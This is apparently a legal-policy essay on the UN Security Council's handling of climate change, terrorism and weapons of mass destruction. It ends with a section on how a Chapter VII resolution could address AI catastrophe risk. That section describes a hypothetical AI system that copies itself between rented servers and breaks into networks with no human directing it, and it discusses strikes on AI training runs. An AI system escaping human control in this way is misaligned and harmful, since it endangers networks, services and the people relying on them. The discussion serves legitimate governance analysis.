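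Members did agree on a presidential statement that afternoon, which the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011) reproduces in full. In its main sentence, the Council expressed concern that the "possible adverse effects" of a changing climate "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats". The Council was saying that climate change might make other threats worse, and did not call it a threat itself. As a practical step, it asked the Secretary-General to include "contextual information" on climate in his reports where climate was driving a conflict.

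### One region at a time

The Council found it easier to mention the climate when it was dealing with a particular war. In March 2017 it adopted *Resolution 2349 (2017)* on the Lake Chad Basin, where Boko Haram and Islamic State were fighting four governments. In paragraph 26 it recognised the adverse effects of climate change "among other factors" on the region's stability, through water scarcity, drought and food insecurity, and emphasised that governments and the UN needed to assess and manage these risks. The Council ranked terrorism higher, describing it in the preamble as "one of the most serious threats to international peace and security".

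The Council later used almost the same words about West Africa and the Sahel. Climate Home News' *Climate change affecting stability across West Africa and Sahel* reported that the Council had identified climate change as "a driver of conflict" there, and that the 2017 resolution had linked the shrinking of Lake Chad to the rise of Boko Haram. Both descriptions go further than the Council did. Paragraph 26 of the resolution concerns the region's stability and does not mention the lake's size or any armed group.

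By 2021 the Council had referred to the security effects of climate change in texts on Somalia, Darfur, South Sudan, Mali, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cyprus and Iraq, among others. China and Russia tolerated most of these references, but other members sometimes objected. Talmon (2021), an international lawyer, describes a resolution on one country for which Germany proposed such a reference, pointing to floods that had destroyed crops and led to communal violence. The United States strongly opposed the reference, and the Council left it out.

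### The German draft of 2020

Germany wanted a resolution that covered climate-linked conflict in general rather than one war at a time. During its term on the Council, it wrote a draft with nine other members, so the draft had at least ten likely votes, one more than the minimum of nine. Clean Energy Wire reports that the draft would have set up a way for the UN to identify potential climate-linked conflicts, with a special representative reporting regularly to the Council. Nauru had asked for such a representative nine years earlier.

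The Trump administration made clear that it would oppose Germany's draft, and China and Russia also resisted it strongly. With three permanent members against it, Germany never put the draft to a vote. Germany instead set up an Informal Expert Group on climate and security, which the German Federal Foreign Office presented as a way to make the subject a regular part of the Council's work. States join such a group voluntarily and no member can veto it, but it cannot adopt anything on the Council's behalf.

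The United States changed sides after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. Ireland and Niger took up the German text that September. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) describes one read-through and one round of negotiations, in which twelve members asked only for minor changes. Russia said it would not engage any further. When Ireland and Niger tried to settle the text by the silence procedure on 29 November, China, India and Russia objected in nearly identical letters. Ireland and Niger then dropped a passage about a special representative, but they seem to have held later meetings with the three objectors to persuade them, not to reopen the text.

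### What the draft would have done

The UN Security Council (2021) published the final draft as document S/2021/990. It has twenty-one clauses in the preamble and seventeen operative paragraphs.

Ireland and Niger began the preamble to their draft resolution defensively, by having the Council acknowledge that the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which governments negotiate on emissions, and the Paris Agreement are the primary forums for the global response. The draft also recognised the responsibility of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council for sustainable development, and gave states the primary responsibility for managing climate-related security risks.

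The main claim is in the tenth clause, which lists effects such as drought, floods and rising seas. According to the clause, these "can lead to" water scarcity, hunger and displacement, "potentially leading to social tension" and adding to the risk of conflict, and so would pose "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". A separate clause on small islands expresses deep concern that the loss of territory "may have implications for international peace and security".

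In the operative paragraphs the Council mostly gave instructions to UN staff.

| Paragraph | Main verb | Addressee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Expresses its intention" | The Council itself | Considering conflict analysis that includes the climate |
| 2 | "Requests" | The Secretary-General | Making climate-related security risk "a central component" of conflict prevention |
| 3 | "Requests" | The Secretary-General | A report within two years on countries and regions already on the agenda |
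| 4 | "Invites", "requests" | The Secretary-General | Climate information in planning and regular reports; better data |
| 5 | "Encourages" | States and scientists | Collaboration and online access to climate data |
| 6 | "Encourages" | The Secretary-General | Support for mediation |
| 7, 11 and 13 | "Encourages", "requests" | UN missions and country teams | Climate in their analysis, specialist staff, and their own environmental impact |
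| 8 | "Requests", "urges" | The Secretary-General; states and organisations | Training for staff |
| 9, 10 and 12 | "Recognises" | Nobody | The importance of research, host countries and civil society |
| 14 | "Welcomes" | Nobody | The Informal Expert Group |
| 15 | "Encourages" | States, regional organisations and the UN | Considering climate-related risks in their own programmes |
| 16 | "Encourages" | The UN's Peacebuilding Commission | Attention to climate in its discussions |
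| 17 | "Decides" | The Council itself | Keeping the subject on its agenda |

This text is weak on the four-step test. It contains no determination, it does not cite Chapter VII, and the Council "decides" only to remain seized of the matter. The paragraphs addressed to states use "urges" and "encourages", so a government could have ignored them without breaking any obligation. "Key risk" is firmer than the "may pose a risk" of the AIDS resolution, but it is not the Charter's language, and the words "can" and "potentially" come before it.

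The Associated Press report *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* (Peltz, 2021) nevertheless described the draft as "casting climate change as a threat to international peace and security", and many people have repeated this. The draft comes closest to that in a preamble clause welcoming the work of regional organisations, such as the African Union, on "climate-related security threats", which is not a finding under Article 39. The confusion is understandable, because the draft's supporters did use the word "threat" in the chamber. Estonia spoke of "a clear and serious threat" and Ireland of "a real and present threat". Speeches on AIDS in 2000 also went further than the text.

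A second error comes from the UN's own press office. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk into Conflict-Prevention* twice describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII when it rejected the draft. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2021), does not support this. The president announced only the vote count and the negative vote of a permanent member. Because the draft failed, the Council adopted nothing that could have rested on Chapter VII. The press summary is marked as unofficial and is also inconsistent about the number of co-sponsors, giving 131 in one place and 113 in the others. The Chapter VII error was unfortunate because Russia had told journalists two weeks earlier that bringing Chapter VII to bear on the climate "might be very dangerous".

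### The vote of 13 December 2021

Twelve members voted for the draft: Estonia, France, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Niger, Norway, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Viet Nam. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it, and China abstained.

The draft had 113 co-sponsors. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) calls this the second-highest number for any draft in the Council's history, after one on Ebola. That ranking is doubtful, because Security Council Report lists 115 co-sponsors for the vaccine resolution of February 2021. Crisis Group adds that some countries tried to sign after the deadline. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, pointed instead to the 80 UN members that had not signed.

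Three of the twelve supporters, France, Kenya and Viet Nam, did not co-sponsor the draft resolution. France feared that a veto would set back work on the issue and urged Ireland to avoid a confrontation, while the United States seems to have wanted a tougher line with Russia. Kenya was unhappy about the UN climate conference in Glasgow a month earlier, where rich countries had offered limited money for adaptation. China had objected to holding the vote, and other members had warned it that voting no could damage its standing in climate diplomacy.

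### The wrong forum

The three objectors argued in their letters that almost every state is a party to the UNFCCC, which works by an inclusive process, whereas the Council has fifteen members and a narrow mandate. India added that the Council does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. Ireland answered that the draft dealt only with climate-related risks in the conflicts on the Council's agenda.

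Ireland was right about the draft, which set no emissions target and named the UNFCCC as a primary forum. But opponents worried about what might follow, and a promise about one resolution could not remove that worry. Nebenzia called the approach "a ticking time bomb". He argued that because the whole world feels the effects of climate change, anyone could use them as a pretext to put almost any country on the Council's agenda.

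This concern is not very convincing as a fear for Russia itself, because the Council would have needed a new resolution to impose sanctions over the climate, and Russia could have vetoed that one too. It makes more sense as a concern about the agenda, which the veto does not cover. Repeated UN reports on climate risk would have given nine members material for raising a country's affairs over Russia's objection. India had more reason to worry than Russia, since it has no veto.

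### The link to conflict

The letters also claimed that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accepted that climate change could affect peace but said that how it led to security risks was "far from clear", and that only analysis of specific situations would be of practical use. Ireland replied that the data existed and was compelling.

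Supporters of Council action on climate change sometimes used poor evidence. In 2011 the head of the UN Environment Programme told the Council that ten of its peacekeeping operations, costing $35 billion, had gone to countries where natural resources had played a key role in conflict. But natural resources include oil and diamonds, so these figures don't show that climate change contributed to the conflicts.

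The better evidence is mixed. Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013) and estimated that conflict between groups became about 14 per cent more frequent with each standard deviation of change towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues disputed this the following year, objecting to the choice of studies and to the pooling of very different kinds of violence.

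For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues asked experts who had disagreed in print for their separate judgements. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but they thought poverty and weak states mattered much more. They were least sure about how climate affected conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, concluded in 2022 that climate's influence on conflict was weak compared with that of socioeconomic factors.

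This is enough to support the draft as written. Ireland and Niger needed to claim only that climate makes some conflicts worse, which few researchers deny, and they did so with suitable caution. It would not be enough to support a statement that climate change in general is causing wars. China's point about mechanisms fairly summarizes what researchers do not know, but it is an odd reason to oppose a draft whose main purpose was to find out more. Russia answered that peacekeepers with a little training would produce poor analysis. That might well have happened, though the draft also called for better data and work with scientific institutions.

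### Who should pay

India said that the attempt to link climate with security obscured the lack of progress under the UNFCCC, and that developed countries should provide $1 trillion in climate finance. China warned that developed countries would gain "new excuses" to avoid their historical responsibilities. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, suggested that the Council set up a mechanism to monitor whether those countries kept their promises. Crisis Group took this as a criticism of the draft's Western supporters, not a serious proposal.

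Kenya made the same complaint, which carries more weight because Kenya voted for the draft. Its ambassador noted that some of the draft's strongest supporters on the Council had backed weakening commitments in Glasgow, and asked what had changed for them since. They had no good answer. The United States said that Council action would complement the Paris Agreement, which is true, but this would not provide any money.

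Still, the complaint is about the conduct of rich governments, and rejecting the draft did nothing to make them pay. Many of the countries that climate finance is meant to help wanted the resolution. The co-sponsors included 26 of the 54 African states and nearly two-thirds of those in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nebenzia said this was because donors impose their views on countries that have no choice. Niger does not fit this explanation well, because it co-wrote the text and described itself as living with the problem.

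### Niger's question

After the vote, Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council had adopted a resolution on COVID-19 but could not adopt one on climate change. The four attempts to bring a non-military danger before the Council suggest an answer.

| Danger | Speed | Position of the affected states | Possible cost to permanent members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, 2000 | Years | Broad support, some worry about sovereignty | Very small, since the text was mostly about peacekeepers | Unanimous: "may pose a risk" |
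| Ebola, 2014 | Cases doubling every three weeks | Three presidents had asked for help | Aid that the main donors had already announced | Unanimous: "constitutes a threat" |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Weeks | All states affected, with no common request | Blame for the virus; limits on counter-terrorism, which the text exempted | Unanimous after a hundred days: "likely to endanger" |
| Climate change, 2021 | Decades | Small islands and Sahel states among those asking for action | Scrutiny of emissions; a precedent for intervention | Vetoed: "key risk" |

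Urgency explains some of the difference. In September 2014, a month's delay would have meant more than twice as many Ebola cases. The Council was under no comparable pressure to decide on climate change in December 2021, and a government that blocked the draft resolution could not be blamed for any particular death. But AIDS was also a slow danger, and the Council adopted its resolution on AIDS unanimously, so a danger need not be sudden for the Council to adopt a resolution on it.

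The consent of affected states mattered a great deal for Ebola. Small island states had asked just as clearly for Council action on climate change since 2007, without success. An Ebola resolution concerned action in the countries that asked for it, but any serious action on climate change would have to take place mainly in the large emitters, which had not asked for it. In 2021 the four largest national emitters of carbon dioxide were China, the United States, India and Russia, and all but the United States declined to support the draft.

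The burden on permanent members is therefore the best of the three explanations, provided that it includes burdens they only feared. The draft itself would have imposed none on them. But epidemics end, and the humanitarian pause in Resolution 2532 was for 90 days, whereas a resolution on climate change would have opened a subject with no foreseeable end. Russia's counter-proposal, which China and India joined, fits this account. It was a text on the Sahel that mentioned climate change among other causes of instability. These governments could accept a reference to the climate in one troubled region, but they objected to what Nebenzia called a "generic, automatic connection" that might later be applied to any country.

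None of this made the veto inevitable, since China had similar interests to Russia's and abstained. The United States opposed the German draft in 2020 and co-sponsored its successor the next year, although its emissions and the state of the research had hardly changed. The COVID-19 resolution also nearly failed, since American objections to any mention of WHO held it up for weeks. There are only four cases, and their results depended on one or two governments, so an election in a permanent member state can matter as much as the nature of the danger.

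### Since the veto

Shortly after the vote, de Coning and Krampe (2021) wrote in *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council* that they expected the veto to delay a general resolution by "another year or two". This was too hopeful. Brazil, which shared the objectors' doubts, joined the Council in January 2022, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine the next month left little goodwill for a second attempt.

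Work that needed no new resolution was easier to continue. The Informal Expert Group could keep meeting, and the UN had a small Climate Security Mechanism, founded in 2018 at Sweden's prompting, to help its missions with analysis. The Council also kept holding debates, including one on rising seas under Malta's presidency in February 2023. Members can hold a debate without agreeing on a text, so these debates show little about whether they have moved closer to agreement.

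Vulnerable states made more progress outside the Council. In March 2023 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The court advised in July 2025 that states have binding duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. An advisory opinion cannot be enforced as sanctions can, but this one addresses the cause of climate change, which the 2021 draft resolution did not attempt to do.

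The prospects for a Council resolution on climate change are worse than in 2021 because the United States has changed sides again. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect a year later. He told the General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job", and in January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave the UNFCCC as well. Russia and China argue that the UNFCCC is the proper forum for the issue, whereas his government denies that there is a serious problem to discuss. A new version of the Irish and Nigerien draft would probably face vetoes from both Russia and the United States. China, which abstained in 2021 when Russia's veto was enough to block the text, would again not have to decide whether to block it.

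## How the Council binds all states against a general danger

In 2001 the Security Council ordered all states to act against the financing and support of terrorism, and in 2004 it ordered them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Both times it used Chapter VII and told governments what their own laws had to cover, which goes much further than anything it has done on disease or climate change. Lawyers call such texts law-making resolutions because they impose general, lasting duties on all states and do not depend on one crisis. They are the obvious models for a resolution on artificial intelligence.

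### Terrorism and Resolution 1373

The Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). In the preamble the Council reaffirmed that the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism, constitute a threat to international peace and security". The words "any act" extended the finding beyond these attacks to all international terrorism, and the Council named no country.

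The preamble ends with "Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations", so Chapter VII covers everything that follows. The first operative paragraph opens with "Decides that all States shall" and requires governments to make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt such acts, and stop anyone on their territory from giving those people financial services. The second paragraph requires governments to deny terrorists safe haven, tighten border controls, help with one another's criminal investigations, and make terrorist acts serious offences in national law.

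The Council took much of the resolution's first paragraph from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force. In paragraph 3 the Council only "calls upon" states to join that treaty. A government could therefore refuse to ratify the treaty and still be bound by much of its content.

Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that before 2001 even the Council's boldest measures, such as creating war crimes tribunals and settling borders, dealt with a conflict in a particular place. The Council's earlier sanctions against the Taliban and al-Qaida also applied to particular groups and the people linked to them. Resolution 1373 required governments to freeze the funds of anyone who commits terrorist acts, and each government had to decide who that was. The Council did not define terrorism, which made it easier for repressive governments to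 use the resolution against their opponents.

To follow up, the Council set up a committee of its fifteen members and called upon states to report to the committee within 90 days. It set no penalty for failing to report or act. It expressed its "determination to take all necessary steps" to ensure full implementation, but sanctions on a state that did nothing would have needed another resolution.

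### Weapons of mass destruction and Resolution 1540

In September 2003 President Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and did too little to cover private buyers and sellers. In spring 2004 Pakistan told the Council that it had recently dismantled a smuggling network involving its own nationals and those of several other countries.

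The Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004. The resolution opens by affirming that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The leaders of the Council's members had affirmed this in 1992, but not in a Chapter VII resolution. Talmon (2005) notes in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that the 2004 resolution also added missiles and other means of delivery to the threat.

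Three paragraphs begin by deciding what "all States shall" do.

- Under paragraph 1 they must give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons.
- Under paragraph 2 they must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using them, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of this.
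- Under paragraph 3 they must control the weapons and related materials inside their borders. They have to keep account of them, protect them physically, police the frontier against smuggling, and license exports, with criminal or civil penalties for those who break the export rules.

The word "appropriate" leaves governments considerable discretion. France explained in the debate before the vote that the Council was setting the goals and that each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. Resolution 1540 therefore mainly requires states to pass their own laws. A prosecutor would normally have to charge a smuggler under one of those laws rather than under the resolution itself.

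The Council again created a committee of all its members, this time for no more than two years, and called upon states to send it a first report within six months. In the text, the Council "decides" that states shall pass laws, but only "calls upon" them to report. It is hard to read a duty into "calls upon" here, because the drafters had used "decides" and "shall" a few lines earlier to impose one. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a guide by a disarmament group, almost reverses the duties, saying that the Council calls upon states to pass laws and obliges them to report.

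The resolution contains no penalty either. In paragraph 11 the Council says only that it intends to monitor implementation and to take "further decisions which may be required".

### The five resolutions compared

On the four-step test, Resolutions 1373 and 1540 give the same answer at every step, which none of the resolutions on disease did.

| Resolution | Phrase | Chapter VII | Main verb and addressee | Duty to change national law |
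|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000), HIV/AIDS | "May pose a risk to stability and security" | Not invoked | "Encourages" interested states | None |
| 1373 (2001), terrorism | "Constitute a threat to international peace and security" | Whole resolution | "Decides that all States shall" | Yes, on terrorist acts, their financing and asset freezes |
| 1540 (2004), weapons of mass destruction | "Constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Whole resolution | "Decides that all States shall" | Yes, on prohibitions, security of materials and exports |
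| 2177 (2014), Ebola | "Constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Not invoked | "Calls on" and "urges" states | None |
| 2532 (2020), COVID-19 | "Likely to endanger" international peace and security | Not invoked | "Demands" a ceasefire, with no named addressee | None |

The findings on Ebola and on weapons of mass destruction use identical words, but the Ebola resolution left states free to do nothing, while the weapons resolution obliged them to change their laws. They differ in effect only because the weapons resolution invoked Chapter VII and used a binding verb. Both law-making resolutions also use the longer phrase "international peace and security", which is further evidence against Pobjie's view that the phrase suggests a finding was not made under Article 39.

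### Whether the Council may legislate

Six governments outside the Council, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for a public debate before the vote on Resolution 1540. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) records that more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at the debate, which was held on 22 April 2004. By then, the five permanent members had spent five months negotiating the draft among themselves, according to Pakistan, which held an elected seat.

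Many speakers disputed the Council's authority to pursue the aim in this way, though almost nobody disputed the aim itself. Algeria said that the Charter clearly gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community. India feared that combining legislation with Chapter VII would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" It would not accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Pakistan thought that a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto should not supervise everyone else's restraint.

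Pakistan also disputed the finding itself, saying that the danger of terrorists acquiring these weapons "may be real, but it is not imminent" and was therefore not a threat to the peace under Article 39. This argument is weak, since Article 39 does not mention imminence and the Council's leaders had called proliferation a threat twelve years earlier. Six days later Pakistan voted for the resolution, which contained the finding.

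Matthew Happold, one of the critics whom Talmon cites, made a better legal objection in 2003. He argued that the Council may respond only to specific situations or conduct, not to general categories of threat, so it exceeded its powers when it imposed open-ended duties in Resolution 1373. Police powers are usually used only in response to specific situations. But Article 39 of the Charter covers "any threat to the peace", the list of measures in Article 41 is open, and neither article requires a threat to have a particular location. Colombia named Article 41 in 2001 as the legal basis of Resolution 1373.

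The lack of an end date is more troubling. Talmon says that ordinary Council measures last until they achieve their purpose, which is usually when a state stops acting unlawfully. In principle the same applies to law-making resolutions, but he sees no prospect of an end to the fight against terrorism or proliferation. States normally accept permanent duties by ratifying a treaty, which they can refuse to do.

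The sponsors mainly answered that the treaties left a gap and that filling it by negotiation would take years. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that "time is not on our side". Even critics largely accepted that there was a gap. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) lists Algeria, India, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland among the states that questioned the Council's role, and all five also appear in Talmon's list of governments that recognised a gap. Several states wanted the resolution to be temporary. New Zealand called it a "critical stopgap measure" and wanted work on a treaty to start at once. Governments concluded a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, but more than twenty years later no single treaty has replaced Resolution 1540.

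The sponsors were less consistent about whether they were legislating. Britain presented the draft as a cooperative approach, while Spain, another sponsor, said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, who presided over the Council that month, had told reporters that it would need to do more legislative work of this kind, according to Talmon. Pakistan voted for the resolution but said afterwards, in the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

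The unanimous vote is weaker evidence than the sponsors suggested, because only fifteen governments cast it and the other 176 members had just four minutes each to object. States' later conduct is better evidence. Costa Rica said in 2001 that the Council had "enacted legislation for the rest of the international community", yet every UN member eventually filed a first report under Resolution 1373. Jeremy Greenstock, the British chairman of its committee, was struck that governments brought him questions about substance rather than complaints about the Council. In 2014 the Council ordered states to prosecute people who travel abroad for terrorism, and in 2017 it required them to develop systems for passenger data.

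Governments did not always accept such law-making, though. In July 2002 the Council asked the International Criminal Court to hold off for a year on prosecuting peacekeepers from states outside the court. The United States had insisted on this to protect its own personnel. New Zealand complained of a "generic resolution" that responded to no particular facts, and Wang names many other objectors, from Canada to Cuba. The Council renewed the exemption once, and in 2004 the United States gave up seeking a second renewal. Governments seem to object much less to Council law-making when they share its purpose.

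Wang reads the record more sceptically than Talmon does. He denies that the Council has acquired a legislative power and says that it has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade, having learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540. The 2017 text is an exception. He nevertheless holds that the existing resolutions are binding, because in his view the Council misused its powers without exceeding them. This position is awkward because courts that recognise misuse of power normally treat it as a reason to annul an act. A simpler view is that the Council had the power to adopt these resolutions, provided it found a threat to the peace, and that member states have confirmed this by complying.

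### The fear of force

Much of the argument in 2004 was about Chapter VII. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq the year before, relying on earlier Council resolutions that most governments did not think authorized the invasion. Delegates therefore worried that a powerful state might treat a breach of Resolution 1540 as permission to attack. Pakistan pointed to the draft's promise to combat threats "by all means".

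Brazil and Algeria proposed leaving out Chapter VII and relying on Article 25 alone, a position the Namibia opinion supported. Spain replied that citing Chapter VII would make the text "unequivocally" binding. The Council kept the reference to Chapter VII and did not adopt Brazil's fallback proposal to limit it to the first three paragraphs.

Britain assured the meeting that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision", and Germany said much the same, but the sponsors did not write this into the resolution. The Philippines accepted the assurances as "articles of faith". That description was fair, but the assurances have some legal value, because a government that claimed an implied right to use force would have to explain away the sponsors' own statements.

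### What states have done under Resolution 1540

Two years after the vote, about a third of UN members had still sent no report. The Council extended the committee's mandate for two more years in April 2006 and has kept extending it since. By the committee's latest full review, in 2022, more than 180 of the 193 members had reported at least once. Most of those that had not were poor countries, many of them in Africa, though North Korea had not reported either.

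A report is only a government's description of its own laws. The committee's checklist for its 2016 review had 64,076 possible measures (cited in Wang), or 332 for each member state. This total includes every measure on the list, whether or not states had taken it. No small country could complete such a list without help. The Council foresaw this problem and, in paragraph 7, invited richer states to offer assistance, but it created no fund and obliged nobody to pay.

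The 2016 and 2022 reviews both recorded progress and found that much remained to be done. In 2016 the Council told the committee to pay particular attention to enforcement, the financing of proliferation, export controls and the security of materials. Controls on biological materials have lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical ones. One likely reason is that the nuclear and chemical treaties have international agencies with inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. The Council could order states to secure their pathogens, but it did not create a body to check that they had done so. In 2004 Pakistan warned that biological weapons were the likeliest for terrorists to acquire. It also complained that a protocol to verify the convention had been "summarily rejected" after governments had negotiated on it for eight years.

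South Africa had also foreseen difficulty because the draft had no agreed list of controlled items, and the same materials are found in hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. In the final text the Council only recognised that national lists are useful, so two governments can both claim to comply while controlling different things.

It is impossible to say whether all this has prevented an attack. No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, but none had before 2004 either. Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s, in areas where requiring states to pass laws was of little use because neither government could enforce them. Elsewhere the resolution has probably made smuggling harder, since many countries previously had no relevant export controls, which left prosecutors no legal basis to act against the trade.

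The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state solely for failing to carry out Resolution 1540. Several governments accepted the resolution as a stopgap, but its committee now has a mandate until 30 November 2032, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms. The committee should complete another full review in 2027.

### Why these resolutions passed

Fear helped in both 2001 and 2004, but it also mattered that the targets had no seat in the UN, so no delegation had to defend al-Qaida or a nuclear smuggler. The Council defined a non-state actor in Resolution 1540 as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a government's own weapons scientists fall outside the prohibitions in paragraph 2.

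The Philippines found it ironic that it had no such weapons but would carry the same duties as countries that produced them. The permanent members gave up almost nothing. They could keep and improve their nuclear arsenals, and paragraph 5 left their rights and obligations under existing treaties unchanged. Many governments wanted the resolution to give disarmament a larger place, because destroyed weapons cannot be stolen. The sponsors mentioned disarmament in the preamble, but Spain acknowledged that the resolution would "in no way" make nuclear powers disarm faster.

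Pakistan, an elected member with a nuclear programme, also won protection by bargaining. It had no veto, but the sponsors wanted unanimity and revised the draft three times. They limited the references to treaty obligations to states that had joined the treaties, and Pakistan had not joined the nuclear one. They also inserted the word "henceforth". Pakistan, whose smuggling scandal was only months old, took this to mean that the resolution would not apply to past events. After voting in favour, its ambassador said that Pakistan would accept no inspection of its nuclear sites. At China's request, the sponsors also removed a reference to interdiction, the stopping of suspect cargoes in transit.

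A failed draft resolution from 2024, which Wang discusses, suggests how much these exemptions mattered. The United States and Japan proposed it to oppose placing nuclear weapons in orbit, at a time when the United States was accusing Russia of developing such a weapon. The draft mostly restated a 1967 treaty and called upon states not to develop these weapons, so it was far milder than Resolution 1540. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's bad relations with the West probably don't fully explain the veto, because relations were already bad in November 2022, nine months after the invasion of Ukraine, when Russia let the Council extend the 1540 committee for ten years.

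## What a Chapter VII resolution on AI could order

Lawyers have done little work on how the Council would justify a binding resolution on AI catastrophe risk, the risk that an AI system causes mass harm because it escapes human control or someone misuses it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, written after a Council meeting on AI in September 2026, calls the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "underdeveloped". The justification depends on what has happened, because a feared experiment, an escaped system and a terrorist plot raise quite different problems.

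### A training run that other states fear

Suppose a state hosts a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, and other governments fear that nobody will be able to control the result. They could use force to stop it under Article 51 only if there were an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider what the United States could lawfully do about China's AI programme. They conclude that developing AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. An accidental loss of control is even further from an armed attack, because nobody intends to attack.

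Under the Charter, the right of self-defence depends on whether there has been an armed attack, and states have built nuclear arsenals without giving their rivals a legal right to bomb them. The ICJ also refused to extend self-defence to Uganda's "legitimate security interests". Some writers on strategy take a different view of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build it, and will attack the rival's data centres with cyber operations or even missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* goes further and claims a right to act, arguing that the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotaging it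 is self-defence.

*Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' draft treaty against superintelligence also relies on Article 51. It argues that the danger is so large and fast that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions", including strikes on AI hardware in states that have not joined the treaty. States that joined would arguably have consented to such action in advance, but those that stayed out would not have, and under Article 103 the Charter's ban on force prevails over the treaty. Only the Security Council could make a strike on a state outside the treaty lawful. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first, except in an emergency.

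The Council could act without proving an attack. It could find that the training run is a threat to the peace and use Article 40 to call on the host government to suspend the run while inspectors examine it. Article 40 suits this case better than it suited Ebola, because the host government can order the run to stop. If the government refused, the Council could order other states to stop selling it chips.

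Governments could still take some actions without the Council's support. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would usually not amount to a use of force, though it might be unlawful intervention if it was meant to coerce the other government.

### A system that nobody directs

In the second case, an AI system is copying itself between rented servers in several countries and breaking into networks, and no person is directing it. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Council on 23 September 2026 that his company was the first to publicly disclose a cyberattack by an autonomous agent (dpa-AFX, 2026). Lawyers judge whether something is an armed attack by its scale and effects, and an intrusion of that kind would not normally qualify. If a system shut down hospitals and power stations and many people died, it might qualify, but it would still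 be unclear who had attacked.

Responsibility is easier to assign for a military system than for an escaped commercial one, which no state deployed. If a navy's autonomous vessels mistook a passing warship for an attacker and sank it, the state that deployed them would be responsible, although lawyers could argue about whether an accident is an armed attack.

Some governments claim that Article 51 lets them use force against armed groups in another country when its government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, calls this reading controversial. Even under this reading, the group must have carried out an armed attack. Software that acts for nobody is hardly a group, and the government on whose territory it runs may be willing to switch off the servers once told where they are.

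The Council does not have to identify an attacker. Under Article 41 it could order all states to make network operators block the system, make cloud companies close the accounts it is using, and preserve the records that investigators will need. It matters most in this case that the Council's powers do not depend on an armed attack. Self-defence allows force against an attacker, but governments would need every country that holds a copy of the system to act at once.

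### A group designing a biological weapon

In the third case, a group is using an AI model to design a pathogen. If the group releases one and causes mass deaths, many governments would accept that it has carried out an armed attack. Before a release, a state that wanted to strike the group abroad would have to show that an attack was imminent and that the host government would not or could not stop it. The state would have no case for force if the local police were ready to make arrests.

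Resolution 1540 already contains the finding the Council needs. Its ban on private biological weapons applies whatever means a group uses, including AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Council a narrow agreement to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. For private groups, such a ban would mostly repeat Resolution 1540.

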